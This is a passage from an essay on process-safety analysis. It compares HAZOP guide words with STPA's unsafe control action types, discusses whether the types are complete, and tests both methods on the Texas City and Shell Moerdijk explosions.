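In the last row, the operator performs the step "wrong" by following the procedure, and the safeguard is that operators usually don't follow it. The team found the fault even though the worksheet lists the guide phrase as the deviation and leaves the specifics to the causes column, much the kind of blurring that Primatech criticizes.

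Bridges and Clark advise a team to screen the procedures first and use the long set only for those with extreme hazards. They recommend the two-word form for less complex tasks and lower consequences, or for a leader who knows the long set well enough to make up for what the short one leaves out. For simple or low-hazard tasks, which they say make up most of a plant's procedures, they replace guide words with a "what-if" review. The team reads the whole procedure and asks what mistakes could lead to the consequences it cares about. They say that teams seldom use the long set and that leaders new to these methods tend to overdo the analysis. By 2019 Bridges and Al-Zahrani were calling the two-word form "normally optimal" for procedures.

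The case for the two-word form is largely that it saves time. After an explosion in 1989 that killed more than twenty people, Phillips agreed with the American government to analyse its rebuilt polyethylene units in every mode of operation. A team led by Bridges spent two and a half 40-hour weeks applying the seven guide words to about 700 steps, or between eight and nine minutes a step. Bridges and Clark estimate that using the two-word form for many of the tasks would have brought this under two weeks with "little or no loss of thoroughness", but nobody repeated the review to test the estimate. The saving would have been upwards of a fifth, which is less than one might expect from cutting seven words to two. This is presumably because teams spend most of the time discussing causes and safeguards, which takes as long whichever word prompts the discussion.

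Sorting the guide words under two headings doesn't settle the question either. Logically, "more", "less" and "other than" all describe ways of performing a step wrong, but a tired team that hears "performed wrong" may think of only one or two ways and move on. Bridges and Clark accept something like this when they say that an experienced leader must compensate for the short form's weaknesses.

### Would two words have exposed Texas City?

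Chemical plants that run continuously are shut down for perhaps 5 per cent of the year or less. Bridges and Clark list 47 major accidents between 1987 and 2010, of which 31, or 66 per cent, happened during startup, shutdown, maintenance and other non-routine work. If those periods take up 5 per cent of the time, the accident rate during them is higher by a factor of

(0.66 / 0.05) ÷ (0.34 / 0.95) ≈ 37,

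which fits their own range of 30 to 50. The figure is rough. They chose the accidents themselves, and the list includes batch plants, to which the 5 per cent doesn't apply. Still, the direction is plausible, since operators get less practice at startups and often have some of the usual safeguards switched off.

The best-known startup on the list is the one at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, where an explosion killed 15 people and injured more than 170. Liquid had overfilled a column in the isomerization unit. The column had a "high-high" level switch to warn of a dangerously high level. According to Bridges and Clark, the refinery's HAZOP team had reviewed the unit in steady operation and judged the switch not critical. The team expected instruments in neighbouring units to show that something was wrong, and an operator to notice the level on the sight glass during rounds, made twice a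 shift.

Neither safeguard was reliable during a startup. Operators routinely filled the column above the switch, so it could give no further warning, and readings in the neighbouring units fluctuate then anyway. Bridges and Clark claim that a review of the startup, using a what-if analysis and the two-word form, would "likely" have identified the switch as critical. The team might also have recommended moving the switch higher and connecting it to cut off the feed.

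Consultants who sell such reviews made this judgement in hindsight, and no team tested it by giving the old procedure to people who didn't know the outcome. The argument for reviewing the startup is strong, because the stated reasons for trusting the other safeguards depended on steady operation. The argument for the two guide words is weaker, because any serious review of the startup could have led a team to question the switch, and the consultants don't separate the contribution of the guide words from that of the what-if analysis. A team would also have had to learn that overfilling was routine. "Step performed wrong" might have prompted an operator to mention it, if the operators present still thought of it as wrong.

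## Do the two lists cover the same cases?

Astah's *UCA Table*, a manual page for software that helps analysts fill in STPA tables, calls the four types "guide words", which is HAZOP's term. The term fits because each type, like each guide word, prompts someone to imagine a particular way an action could go wrong. If the two lists cover the same cases, it should be possible to pair the types with the guide words.

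The table below is an attempt to do this for the procedural guide words of Bridges and Clark and the timing and speed words that Haugen and Rausand add. It treats each written step as a control action and the person carrying it out as the controller.

| Guide word | STPA type | What the match depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Skip (or No) | Not provided | Nothing |
| Missing | Not provided | Whether the unwritten action is on the control diagram |
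| Out of sequence; early, late, before, after | Wrong timing or order | Nothing |
| More; less | Provided, or wrong duration | Whether the amount is wrong because of a setting or because of how long the action lasts |
| Faster; slower | Provided, or wrong duration | Whether the controller sets the speed |
| Reverse | Provided, or not provided plus provided | Whether the opposite is a setting or a separate command |
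| Other than | Not provided plus provided | Which action replaces the intended one |
| As well as | Provided | Whether anyone has listed the extra action |
| Part of | Not provided, provided, or wrong duration | What the step consists of |

"Skip" and "not provided" match directly. If the operator leaves the feed valve shut, a HAZOP team records a skipped step, and an STPA analyst records a command not provided, along with the context, such as steam already heating the reactor. "Missing" also corresponds to "not provided". An STPA analyst doesn't start from the written procedure, so the entry is the same whether the operator forgot to close a drain valve or the procedure omitted that step. But the analyst will apply the four types to the drain valve only if it is on the control diagram.

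The words for time and order also match directly. Unlike "out of sequence", STPA's third type covers lateness too, so an analyst can find the swapped feed and steam valves from either step. Astah's version of this type, "Too early / Too late", leaves out wrong order. It still covers the same cases, because a step out of order is always early or late relative to its neighbour, but it lacks a prompt to check the order.

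HAZOP's "more" and "less" each correspond to more than one STPA type. Too much feed can enter a reactor because the operator opened the valve too far or left it open too long. A HAZOP team can record both errors under "more", whereas STPA classes the first as "provided", with an excessive setting, and the second as wrong duration. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. A mechanical stop limits how far the valve opens, and a timer limits how long it stays open. A University of Idaho online textbook applies HAZOP's words to time as well as to flow and pressure. Applied to time, "more" means too long or too late, and "less" means too short or too soon. On that reading, each word covers three of STPA's four types.

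"Faster" and "slower" split in the same way, since an operator may set a pump to the wrong speed or take too long over a step. How "reverse" is classified depends on the equipment. If one command sets a motor's direction, the wrong direction is a subtype of "provided". If "open" and "close" are separate commands, an operator who closes a valve instead of opening it has failed to give one command and given another.

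The prompts adapted from Kirwan are harder to place because some are about the written procedure itself. "Unclear" is a reason someone might make a mistake, and STPA doesn't cover reasons until step four. "Wrong action" fits because a worker who follows a faulty procedure gives an unsafe command, which counts as "provided".

Wrong duration is the only type with no directly matching guide word in the table, so a HAZOP team has to find it with words it may already have used for something else.

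### "Other than", "as well as" and "part of"

The HAZOP guide word "other than" combines an omission with a commission. For example, a parent who picks up the wrong bottle fails to give the antibiotic and gives something else. STPA records these as two entries, which may lead to different hazards, such as an untreated infection and a poisoning. HAZOP keeps them in one row, which matches the event more closely, but a team that has spotted the poisoning may forget about the infection. An STPA analyst considers both but may not notice that a single slip causes them.

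Under Primatech's definitions, "as well as" applies only when the person achieves all of the intention, "part of" when they achieve some of it, and "other than" when they achieve none. No single guide word therefore covers a person who achieves some of the intention and also does something extra, such as a parent who gives half a dose and then makes up the rest with a different medicine. A HAZOP team has to combine two words to describe this, and an STPA analyst has to write two entries.

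"As well as" matches "provided" when the extra action is a command already listed. If the operator opens the steam valve along with the feed valve, an STPA analyst will find this under "open the steam valve", in the context of a reactor with no feed in it yet. But suppose the parent gives the antibiotic together with a cold remedy, and the two shouldn't be taken together. A diagram drawn to analyse the antibiotic probably doesn't include "give cold remedy", and the four types prompt an analyst to vary the commands on the diagram, not to look for new ones. The analyst could still write "gives the antibiotic when the child has just had a cold remedy", but only after thinking of other medicines as a relevant condition. "As well as" prompts a HAZOP team to ask what else the parent might give.

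The extra thing may not be an action. If the feed contains water, the STPA entry would be "opens the feed valve when the feed contains water". This is again "provided", but that type doesn't help the reviewer think of the water, which is the difficult part.

"Part of" is even harder to match to an STPA type. Suppose a step tells the operator to let in chemicals A and B together, and the reactor is safe with both or neither but overheats with A alone. If the operator opens only valve A, the STPA entry is "does not open valve B", which looks harmless until the analyst adds "while A is flowing". Leveson and Thomas allow earlier actions as part of the context, so STPA can express the case. But "not provided" does little to make an analyst think of a half-finished step, which "part of" describes directly.

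In other cases, "part of" matches a different type. Stopping the antibiotic on day three is a wrong duration if the whole course is one action. Opening a valve only halfway is "provided" with too weak a setting, though a HAZOP team might record it under "less" rather than "part of". The match also depends on how the team divides the procedure. If the leader splits "open A and B" into two lines, as Bridges and Clark advise, the team can find the omission by applying "skip" to the second line, but it still has to remember that A is flowing.

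These two guide words are also easy to confuse. For time, the University of Idaho's table lists "missing actions" under "as well as" and "extra actions" under "part of", which is the opposite of Primatech's definitions. For flow, it lists "contamination" under "part of", so the table probably swaps the two columns. A team using it would still consider both deviations, but anyone counting findings by guide word would get the wrong totals.

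### SHARD and the seven failure modes

Other engineers have made lists much like STPA's. In the 1990s, computer scientists at the University of York tried HAZOP on software. *Experience with the application of HAZOP to computer-based systems* (McDermid, Nicholson and colleagues, 1995) summarises what they learned from applying HAZOP and related techniques to four such systems. The York group's own method is SHARD (Software Hazard Analysis and Resolution in Design), which Pumfrey (1999) describes in his doctoral thesis, *The Principled Design of Computer System Safety Analyses*.

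SHARD has five guide words: omission, commission, early, late and value. An analyst applies them to the information that passes between parts of a program. A message may not arrive, arrive when there should be none, arrive too early or too late, or have the wrong content. The first four guide words correspond to STPA's first three types. "Value" covers the subtypes of STPA's "provided" in which an action has the wrong strength or direction. SHARD has no guide word for duration, which is reasonable for messages that, like STPA's instantaneous commands, have no duration.

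Two groups concerned with software arrived at nearly the same categories, one starting from HAZOP and the other from control theory. This suggests that the categories suit software well, but it is weak evidence that they are complete, because both lists could omit the same thing.

In *Using STPA in an ISO 26262 compliant process*, a thesis on safety analysis for cars, Mallya (2015) identifies a possible gap. She compares STPA with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), in which engineers list the ways each part or function could fail. One version of FMEA uses seven failure modes: omission, excessive, incomplete, erratic, uneven, too slow and too fast. To compare the lists, she splits STPA's third type into late, early and wrong order, and its fourth into applied too long and stopped too soon, which also gives seven entries.

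Mallya says a detailed pairing is beyond the scope of her thesis and adds that each industry or analyst can change the categories. The following table, which also includes SHARD, is therefore only a plausible pairing.

| STPA type | SHARD | Seven failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | Omission | Omission |
| Provided | Commission; value | Excessive; incomplete |
| Wrong timing or order | Early; late | Too slow; too fast |
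| Wrong duration | None | Excessive; incomplete; too slow; too fast |
| No clear match | None | Erratic; uneven |

"Too slow" and "too fast" appear twice because the worksheets mark them as more time and less time. More time could mean either that the function takes too long or that its result comes late. The seven modes also have no clear entry for a function that happens when it shouldn't. Autobrake braking during a normal takeoff would have to count as "excessive", because any braking then is too much. Another FMEA list that Mallya quotes, from an American automotive standard, includes "unintended function" for such cases.

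"Erratic" and "uneven" concern variation, for which Mallya finds no explicit category in STPA. If brakes repeatedly grip and release, for example, each release could count as stopping too soon and each new grip as an unwanted command, but the problem is the pattern. The same pattern is correct in a skid, when the BSCU is supposed to pulse the brakes. STPA can describe the fault by including recent history in the context, as in "provides the Brake command just after releasing the brakes, when the wheels are not skidding", but an analyst with only the four types is unlikely to think of that.

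Mallya also criticizes the four types for not mentioning magnitude. She accepts that "provided" could cover it but would prefer an explicit category. She reports that Becker and Hommes, who developed SafetyHAT, an STPA tool for transport systems, added two categories based on their experience. One is for a safe command of the wrong intensity, and the other is for a safe command that is "executed incorrectly". The 2018 handbook doesn't count incorrect execution as an unsafe control action and leaves it to step four.

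The scope of the unsafe control action types has changed over time. In a 2013 dissertation, the first type still read "not provided or is not followed", which included a correct command that the equipment ignored. Whether the four types are complete therefore depends on which version is meant and what the types are supposed to cover.

### Are the four types "provably complete"?

Leveson and Thomas write that the four categories in the 2018 version are "provably complete" and that there is no other category of unsafe control action, but they don't include a proof. Engineers have long wanted such a guarantee. *Formalisation of failure mode analysis of control systems*, a report from the Danish research centre at Risø that predates STPA by decades, gives completeness or thoroughness as the main motive for its formal treatment, and automation as a further possibility.

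The material for a proof is in the dissertation with the older wording, Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*. Thomas writes an unsafe control action as four elements:

(SC, T, CA, Co)

SC is the source controller, CA is the control action, and T is the type, which is either "provided" or "not provided". Co is the context, a set of variables with a value for each, such as "train motion: stopped" and "emergency: yes". The combination must also be able to cause one of the listed hazards.

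With these definitions, the proof is short. Suppose we have one controller, one of its commands, and a full description of the situation at some moment. The controller either gives the command at that moment or doesn't, so if its choice leads to a hazard, the hazard comes either from giving the command or from not giving it. STPA's first two types cover both cases.

So the first two types are complete, and the other two must be special cases of them. For timing, Thomas replaces "too early" or "too late" with the condition that makes the moment wrong. For example, he restates a space station's robotic arm capturing a visiting vehicle too early as the arm capturing it while its thrusters are on. For duration, he treats stopping as a separate command, so a train's door controller has four commands: open the doors, stop opening them, close them, and stop closing them. The table applies this method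 to several cases. The first two restatements are his.

| Usual description | Restated as one of two cases |
|---|---|
| The arm captures the vehicle too early | Provides "capture" while the vehicle's thrusters are on |
| The pilot starts a passing manoeuvre too late | Provides "pass" after the clearance has expired |
| The train doors open too late in an emergency | Does not provide "open" when the train has been stopped for more than X seconds |
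| Autobrake stops too soon on landing | Provides "stop braking" above taxiing speed |
| Autobrake keeps the wheels locked too long | Does not provide "stop braking" before the next touchdown |
| Autobrake brakes too weakly | Provides "brake gently" when the landing needs hard braking |

The restatements show that "too late" includes two different problems. The pilot's late action is itself dangerous because the clearance no longer applies. With the train doors, the delay is the danger, and opening them late is still better than not opening them at all. A late dose of antibiotic can involve both problems, since the child goes too long without the medicine and then gets two doses close together. The restatement for weak braking makes "brake gently" and "brake hard" separate commands. Thomas notes that analysts can specify commands at different levels of detail, and recommends starting with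 no more detail than they need.

Whether providing a command is hazardous and whether not providing it is hazardous are separate questions, so an analyst can answer yes to both. When a moving train is on fire, opening the doors could let passengers fall out, but keeping them shut could trap people with the fire. No command from the door controller is safe in that state. Thomas suggests changing the design so that passengers can move to another car while the brakes stop the train.

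### HAZOP's two-word form is not the same pair

Thomas's two cases, "not provided" and "provided", resemble the short form of procedural HAZOP, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". "Step not performed" means the same as "not provided", but "step performed wrong" is narrower than "provided" because it excludes steps performed according to the procedure.

| What the operator does | Two-word HAZOP | Thomas's two cases |
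|---|---|---|
| Doesn't do the step | Step not performed | Not provided |
| Does it differently from what the procedure says | Step performed wrong | Provided |
| Does it exactly as the procedure says | No phrase | Provided |

Suppose the operator opens the steam valve at step 2, as instructed, after the feed pump has stopped unnoticed. Steam then heats a reactor with nothing flowing into it. In Thomas's scheme the entry is "opens the steam valve when no feed is flowing". The two-word form has no departure to record at step 2, because the operator followed the instruction. HAZOP's two phrases cover every departure from the written step but not the hazards of following it, which STPA's two cases include because they cover everything the controller can do with the command.

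A careful HAZOP team could work around this by recording the stopped pump as "missing", because the procedure has no step for checking the flow. Teams also interpret "performed wrong" loosely. The refinery team in Bridges and Clark's worksheet, for example, used it for steps that the procedure listed in the wrong order. Kirwan's "wrong action" would fill the gap more directly. Without one of these, the two-word form is complete only if following the procedure is safe.

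### What the proof takes for granted

Any list that contains "the action happens" and "the action doesn't happen" is complete in this sense, and so is a list with the single entry "something unsafe occurs". The proof therefore gives no reason to prefer STPA's four types to a longer or shorter list that also includes both cases.

It also works only on lists that somebody has already made. Thomas names five: the hazards, the controllers, the commands each controller can give, the variables that matter to the hazards, and the values each variable can take. From these a program can generate every combination. For the train doors, four commands, four variables with two values each and the two types give

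2 × 4 × 2⁴ = 128

candidates. Thomas describes this list as a superset of the real unsafe control actions, so engineers only have to delete the harmless ones and never have to add any. This is true if the five lists are right. If nobody has listed a variable, every candidate that depends on it will be missing, and nothing in the remaining 128 will reveal the gap.

Which actions count as unsafe depends just as much on which hazards are listed. In Thomas's example, doors that stay shut at an ordinary station stop are not hazardous, because the listed hazards don't include inconveniencing passengers. If the railway added that to the list, keeping the doors shut would count as unsafe.

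A command missing from the diagram has no rows, as with the cold remedy. Other errors in the diagram can do less harm, though. Leveson and Thomas consider an analyst who mislabels a control action as feedback. Step three skips it, but step four also looks for missing and delayed feedback, so the analyst should find the same problem there.

Finding the variables is probably the hardest part. In a shorter report with the same title, Thomas (2012) defined them as the variables "referenced" in the hazards, which someone could almost copy from the text. A year later he changed this to variables "relevant" to the hazards, which requires judgment. He demonstrates a method for finding them on a machine that treats tumours with a proton beam. The hazard is that the machine irradiates the wrong part of the patient, so the first variables are the area it is about to irradiate and the areas it must avoid.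 The area it is about to irradiate depends on the patient's position and the beam's target, and the patient's position depends on where the table is and how the patient is lying on it. Each stage suggests more variables, but Thomas concedes that the result still relies on the analyst's ability to identify them.

The engineers then have to judge which candidates are hazardous. In principle, a program could do this if it had a complete and accurate model of the whole system, but Thomas points out that nobody usually has one early in a design. If an engineer wrongly deletes a candidate, the list is no longer complete.

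Finally, the proof covers only what the controller does. It does not cover brakes that fail to respond to a correct command, at least since the words "or is not followed" were removed from the first type. It also does not cover the causes that STPA covers in step four.

### Why a longer list can still help

If two cases are enough, a reviewer might ask why STPA keeps four types and HAZOP needs eight words. Thomas gives a practical reason, reporting that analysts often find more hazardous control actions when "too early" and "too late" are separate entries than when broader categories only imply them. He gives no figures, and this is one researcher's experience, not an experimental result. But it is consistent with SafetyHAT, whose developers added categories that STPA's types or its fourth step arguably already covered.

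One of Thomas's tables shows how this can happen. It covers a valve in a nuclear power plant that isolates a steam generator, which uses heat from the reactor to make steam. The operator may need to close the valve if a tube in the generator ruptures, or if there is a leak in the pipe that brings in water or the one that takes the steam away. Closing it removes a source of cooling, so other cooling systems have to be adequate. Thomas uses one variable for each of these four conditions, which gives 16 contexts. Closing the valve is hazardous in nine of them, which are the eight with inadequate cooling and the one where cooling is adequate but nothing has ruptured or leaked.

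In the other seven contexts, closing the valve is correct. An analysis that stopped there would have let the operator close it at any time in those seven. But Thomas also has columns for "too early" and "too late". Closing too late is hazardous in all seven, and closing too early is hazardous in the four with a ruptured tube. Thomas explains that when it is too early, the pressure in the steam generator is still high, so closing the valve could raise it further and trigger a relief valve. Pressure is not one of the four variables. The two-case method could have included it, but only if someone had already thought of it. Here, the analysis identified it through the timing column.

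Longer lists also have drawbacks. Each additional word adds questions, and many of the answers will be duplicates. A long list can also give a team false confidence. Primatech warns that teams who pick deviations by rote from a standard set are likely to miss important ones, because the guide words are meant to stimulate creative thinking. This warning applies equally to the four unsafe control action types and the eight guide words.

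The two-case method has also exposed a gap in the longer list. According to Thomas, early applications of STPA included actions that stopped too soon but not actions that went on too long. His procedure, which treats "stop" as a command that a controller can fail to give, revealed hazardous control actions that earlier analyses had missed. Only after that, in 2011, did "applied too long" become part of the fourth type.

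## Why can matching lists lead to different findings?

Most entries in the two lists can be paired, but two reviewers of the same step may still disagree about whether there is anything to record, as with the steam valve that an operator opened exactly as instructed. They disagree because the two methods compare the action with different things, and the wording of the lists has little to do with it.

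A procedural HAZOP team measures an action against the written step. Bridges and Clark say the purpose of the review is to work out what accidents could happen when people don't follow the procedures, "not to ensure the procedures are accurate and acceptable". This focus makes sense because people stray from even the best procedure. Bridges and Clark put the chance of a mistake at more than 1 in 100, and at up to 1 in 10 per task when workers are tired, out of practice or rushing to restart a plant. Getting the procedure right is a separate job that comes first. If a company's procedures are less than 80 per cent accurate, Bridges and Clark advise correcting them before reviewing them step by step. This advice works only if someone can tell which parts are accurate.

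An STPA analyst checks the action against the list of hazards, so the entry doesn't depend on whether the action follows the procedure. Leveson and Thomas warn analysts not to assume that the specified functions are safe and correct, or that people will act as expected.

| | The action leads to a hazard | The action leads to no hazard |
|---|---|---|
| The operator follows the step | STPA entry; no HAZOP deviation | Neither |
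| The operator departs from the step | Entry in both | HAZOP deviation, which matters if it causes an operating problem; no STPA entry |

HAZOP produces some findings of its own in the bottom right-hand cell, though an STPA analyst who lists lost production as a loss will also find many of them.

Leveson and Thomas give an example of the top left-hand cell. During a planned test on some Navy aircraft, a pilot followed his instructions to aim at the aircraft in front and tried to fire a dummy missile. The software was designed to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna stood in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live one. A HAZOP team might still have found the problem if it had stated the intention as "a dummy missile leaves the aircraft", because the guide word "other than" suggests a live one. The team would have had less to notice if it had written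 "the pilot selects and fires the dummy". So HAZOP's standard can move a little, depending on how broadly the team states what a step is for.

### The explosion at Moerdijk

The 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, is a harder test. *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015), the report of the independent Dutch accident board, Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid, reconstructs the evening of 3 June. Operators were restarting a unit after replacing its catalyst, the pellets that speed up the reaction. They had to wet the pellets with a trickle of liquid ethylbenzene and then start heating.

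At a local temperature of about 90°C, the ethylbenzene began to react with the catalyst and give off heat. Liquid carried the heat away from the wet pellets, but the temperature around the dry ones climbed until a second reaction produced gas. The gas couldn't escape because an automatic safety device had closed the unit's gas outlet at 22:16. In about two minutes the pressure rose from 7 bar to more than the reactor could hold, and the reactor exploded at 22:48. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and the blast and the burning pellets injured two workers.

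In *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, Leveson reworked the board's findings using an accident analysis based on the same theory as STPA. She notes that, according to Shell, the operators had followed the startup procedure correctly, and infers that the problem must have been in the procedure. The design data set a heating rate of 30°C per hour, but the work instructions left this out, and the operators and a process engineer agreed on 50°C. The instructions also left out the designers' calculation that the unit needed 475 kilograms of nitrogen an hour to spread the liquid over the pellets. The flow that evening was 240 kilograms an hour. Operators had written the instructions, and Leveson adds in her 2026 paper that no safety engineering expert ever reviewed them.

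Obedience explains only part of this case. The unit heated up faster than even the agreed rate, and Shell trained its operators to stabilise, slow down or stop a process that went past its limits. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid concluded that they were wrong to carry on. But Shell allowed exceptions during startups if no unsafe situation could arise, and flows and levels had also fluctuated in earlier startups. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had ever restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happens only every three or four years.

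Nobody worried much about the heating, because everyone believed that ethylbenzene would not react with the catalyst. The belief came from a 1977 laboratory test in which Shell heated the two together to 130°C and found no reaction. Shell later changed the catalyst and adopted a type of reactor in which the liquid trickles over the pellets instead of covering them, but it didn't repeat the test. Leveson describes some missed chances to question the belief. Tests of a new catalyst in 1999 and 2000 concentrated on normal production. In 2011 the manufacturer changed its process, which left much more hexavalent chromium in the pellets, and disclosed this in a safety data sheet without drawing attention to it. A risk screening in 2014 assumed that the new pellets had the same properties as the old ones.

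### What would each list have prompted?

Shell had HAZOP among its methods, but for this unit it chose a "Desk Safety Review" in 1997. That review skipped the heating phase, which Shell considered harmless, and the Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid found no safety study specifically about circulating and heating the liquid. So the accident wasn't a failure of HAZOP, and we can't tell from it what STPA would have done. The entries below are guesses at what competent teams would have written before the accident if they had shared the general belief about ethylbenzene.

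| List | Prompt | Entry | Likely judgment at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | More | Operator heats the unit too fast | Damaged pellets |
| HAZOP | Out of sequence | Operator starts heating before the pellets are wet | Uneven heating, some delay |
| HAZOP | Missing | Instructions give no heating rate or nitrogen flow | Depends on who has seen the design data |
| STPA | Provided | Operator heats the unit while some pellets are dry | No link to a hazard |
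| STPA | Wrong timing | Operator starts heating too soon after circulation begins | No link to a hazard |

Either list would at least have prompted reviewers to discuss the heating step. Both would probably have led them to consider the dangerous combination of heat and dry pellets, but they would then have judged it harmless. A HAZOP team would have had no serious consequence to record in its worksheet. An STPA analyst, who must link every entry to a hazard, would have found no hazard to link. Assuming the worst case wouldn't have helped, because analysts can only choose the worst outcome from those they think are possible.

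The search for causes has the same problem. In STPA's last step, the analyst asks where a controller's beliefs might differ from reality. That should be the right question for an accident caused by a false belief, but an analyst who holds the same belief can't see the difference. Leveson counts the hazard analysts' own mistaken mental model among the important causes of the Moerdijk accident.

The best chance of noticing the hazard at step four was to compare it with the next step. The Onderzoeksraad voor Veiligheid reports that Shell did recognise the danger of dry pellets, hot spots and a runaway reaction in the two later phases, when hydrogen flows through the unit. Someone reviewing the startup with either list might have asked why dry pellets were dangerous at step five and not at step four. The answer would have been that ethylbenzene is inert. The useful follow-up would have been to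 ask how anyone knew this, but neither list includes that question.

The board says that Shell could have foreseen the reaction by running a basic test when it changed the process. Marsh (2023), in *Hydrogenation Reactor Catastrophic Failure*, a summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, draws the same lesson and calls for safeguards to be chosen using measured reaction data. But at a meeting reported in *Boom what happened*, from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI, a Shell safety engineer explained that Shell had left this reaction out of its runaway-reaction experiments because it considered the liquid inert. One lesson she drew was that outsiders should help review the test programme.

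One argument for STPA here doesn't depend on knowing any chemistry. Its diagram can include the managers who approve a new catalyst, and an analyst could write the unsafe control action "approves a catalyst when nobody has tested it with ethylbenzene" without knowing what a test would show. A HAZOP of the startup procedure probably wouldn't find this, since approving a catalyst isn't one of the steps. Leveson's analysis of the accident includes a similar entry, that safety management did not reassess the risks when the catalyst changed. She also suggests recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that break them. However, STPA would have produced a rule that Shell already had. A Shell procedure required the company to know the risks of a change before making it, and the company didn't follow it.

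### Can a HAZOP team question the procedure itself?

Bridges and Clark's review covers more than its stated purpose. Their refinery team found the two steps in the wrong order. It also noticed that "block in" might leave an operator unsure whether to close a valve from the control room, and recommended common terminology. Neither problem is a departure from the procedure. Teams find such problems because operators take part in the review and know how the job is really done.

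At Moerdijk, the operators based the instructions on their experience of earlier maintenance stops, so another group of operators would probably have thought them complete. The word "missing" would have been more useful only if someone who knew the design data had been present. That person could have put the heating rate of 30°C per hour and the nitrogen flow of 475 kilograms back into the instructions.

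Even this might not have prevented the explosion. After the accident, Shell calculated that proper wetting needed a nitrogen flow of about 1,700 kilograms an hour, more than three times the design figure of 475. So a team that caught every difference between the instructions and the design would still have approved a flow that left pellets dry, though the slower heating might have helped. To find that error, somebody had to ask whether the design would keep the pellets wet. A HAZOP team is free to ask this, but the guide words don't lead to it, because "less" means less than the design figure.

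### A step in a sequence, an action in a loop

A written procedure shows what comes before and after each step. A HAZOP team that reaches "heat the ethylbenzene" has just discussed wetting the pellets, so the natural question is whether they are wet yet. STPA's diagram doesn't show the order of steps, because Leveson and Thomas use its vertical axis for authority. The arrows for circulating, heating and feeding in hydrogen would run side by side from the operator to the unit.

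An analyst can restore the order by putting earlier actions in the context, as in "starts heating when the liquid has been circulating for only 45 minutes". Leveson lists almost exactly this among the unsafe actions at Moerdijk. The third type, which includes wrong order, also prompts this. But the analyst has to learn the right order, most likely from the procedure that a HAZOP team would have started with. This takes little work when a procedure exists, and more when the analyst has only the diagram.

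The diagram shows feedback, which a list of steps usually doesn't. "Heat the ethylbenzene" has only one verb, so it stays a single step when a reviewer follows the advice to split a procedure into its verbs. But the panel operator had to keep adjusting the heat by hand while watching the result. The screens showed temperatures but not how fast they were rising, and the reactors had too few sensors to detect a hot spot. At about 21:30 the operator decided the unit was warming too slowly and added heat. The temperature then rose faster than the agreed rate.

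An STPA analyst who drew this loop would have to ask how the operator knows the heating rate. The answer should have worried even someone sure that ethylbenzene was inert, because heating too fast can also damage the pellets. A HAZOP team could reach the same point by asking why an operator might heat "more" than intended, and Bridges and Clark list a confusing display as a possible cause. But the team would have to think of the display, which isn't in the written step.

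### One performer or several controllers

A HAZOP team reviewing a procedure mostly asks how the person following it might do something different, and treats other people and machines as causes or consequences. At Moerdijk, a device closed the gas outlet, an action that was not a step in the procedure. The device worked as designed by keeping liquid out of the flare, where the plant burns off surplus gas, but it also kept the gas in the reactor.

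STPA treats such a device as a controller, so analysts ask the same four questions about its command as about the operator's. "Closes the gas outlet while gas is flowing into the unit" is an entry under "provided". An analyst could have made this entry without knowing about the reaction, because the incoming nitrogen would have raised the pressure anyway. The analyst could also have worked out that the nitrogen would stop once the reactor pressure exceeded the supply pressure, as it did, and that the liquid needs nitrogen to spread properly.

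The outlet had closed and reopened earlier that evening, but when it closed again it stayed shut. Leveson records this twice, once because the control system did not reset it and once because the panel operator did not reopen it. The duplication is deliberate and useful, since either could have prevented the gas build-up and each may have depended on the other to act. She can't say why neither acted, because the accident report doesn't explain it.

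HAZOP can cover more than people's actions. Bridges and Clark say that teams can apply their guide words to any procedure, "even a computer program", so a team could write out the protection device's logic as steps and review those too. A team doing a HAZOP of the equipment might also have asked about "no flow" through the outlet, but in both cases someone has to decide to include that part of the system in the review.

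The STPA analyst also has to decide what to include in the diagram. Leveson and Thomas describe how rental cars once brought the ferries of Washington state to a standstill. A rental company had fitted a security device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices, and nobody could drive the cars off. The cars, devices and ferries all worked as intended. A diagram that included the ferry would make this problem easy to find, but an engineer analysing the security device would have little reason to include a ferry.

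### The conditions assumed at each step

Before a HAZOP starts, Bridges and Clark have the team write down the conditions when the worker begins step 1. The team then usually assumes that everything up to the current step has gone as written, so it considers one departure at a time, with everything else in the plant as it should be. This keeps a long review manageable but hides accidents like Moerdijk, which needed heat, dry pellets and a closed outlet at the same time. A team might well dismiss each of these conditions when the other two are normal.

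An STPA entry can include all three conditions if the analyst thinks of them, as in "adds heat when some pellets are dry and the gas outlet is shut". Because the entry includes the context, someone who wasn't at the meeting can also challenge it. A chemist who read that entry might have asked what happens to dry pellets when they get hot, but would have had much less to question in a row that read only "more heat".

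### Safeguards and causes

Bridges and Clark say the review aims to ensure there are enough safeguards if someone skips a step or does it wrong. An STPA analyst keeps an unsafe control action on the list whatever safeguards exist. At Moerdijk, a HAZOP team that had recognised a possible rise in pressure would have found alarms, relief valves and an emergency depressurising system, and could easily have felt reassured.

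All of these safeguards were weaker than they looked. Alarms sounded regularly during the shift, as the operators expected in a startup. The engineers had sized the relief valves for a different fault, involving the hydrogen supply. The emergency system took up to half an hour to relieve the pressure, but the final rise took two minutes. Keeping the entry open, as STPA does, would have kept these safeguards from falsely reassuring the analysts. But a HAZOP team has to write the safeguards down next to the consequence, and a good team asks whether each one is fast and large enough to handle it. An analyst who has set safeguards aside has to return to them later. HAZOP's practice also gives a reviewer who has only an hour a rough order of priority, which STPA's list doesn't.

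The different reference points also affect the search for causes. A HAZOP team asks why someone would depart from the step, and it would probably have done this well at Moerdijk. Lack of practice is high on Bridges and Clark's list of reasons for error, and the plant's safety report required experienced operators for startups. But if the operator follows the instructions, the team has no departure to explain. An STPA analyst who records "heats at 50°C per hour when the pellets are partly dry" then asks why an operator would think that was right. The answers include a missing limit in the instructions, a screen that doesn't show the rate, and a 1977 test on a different catalyst.

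## What happened when both methods were applied to the same system?

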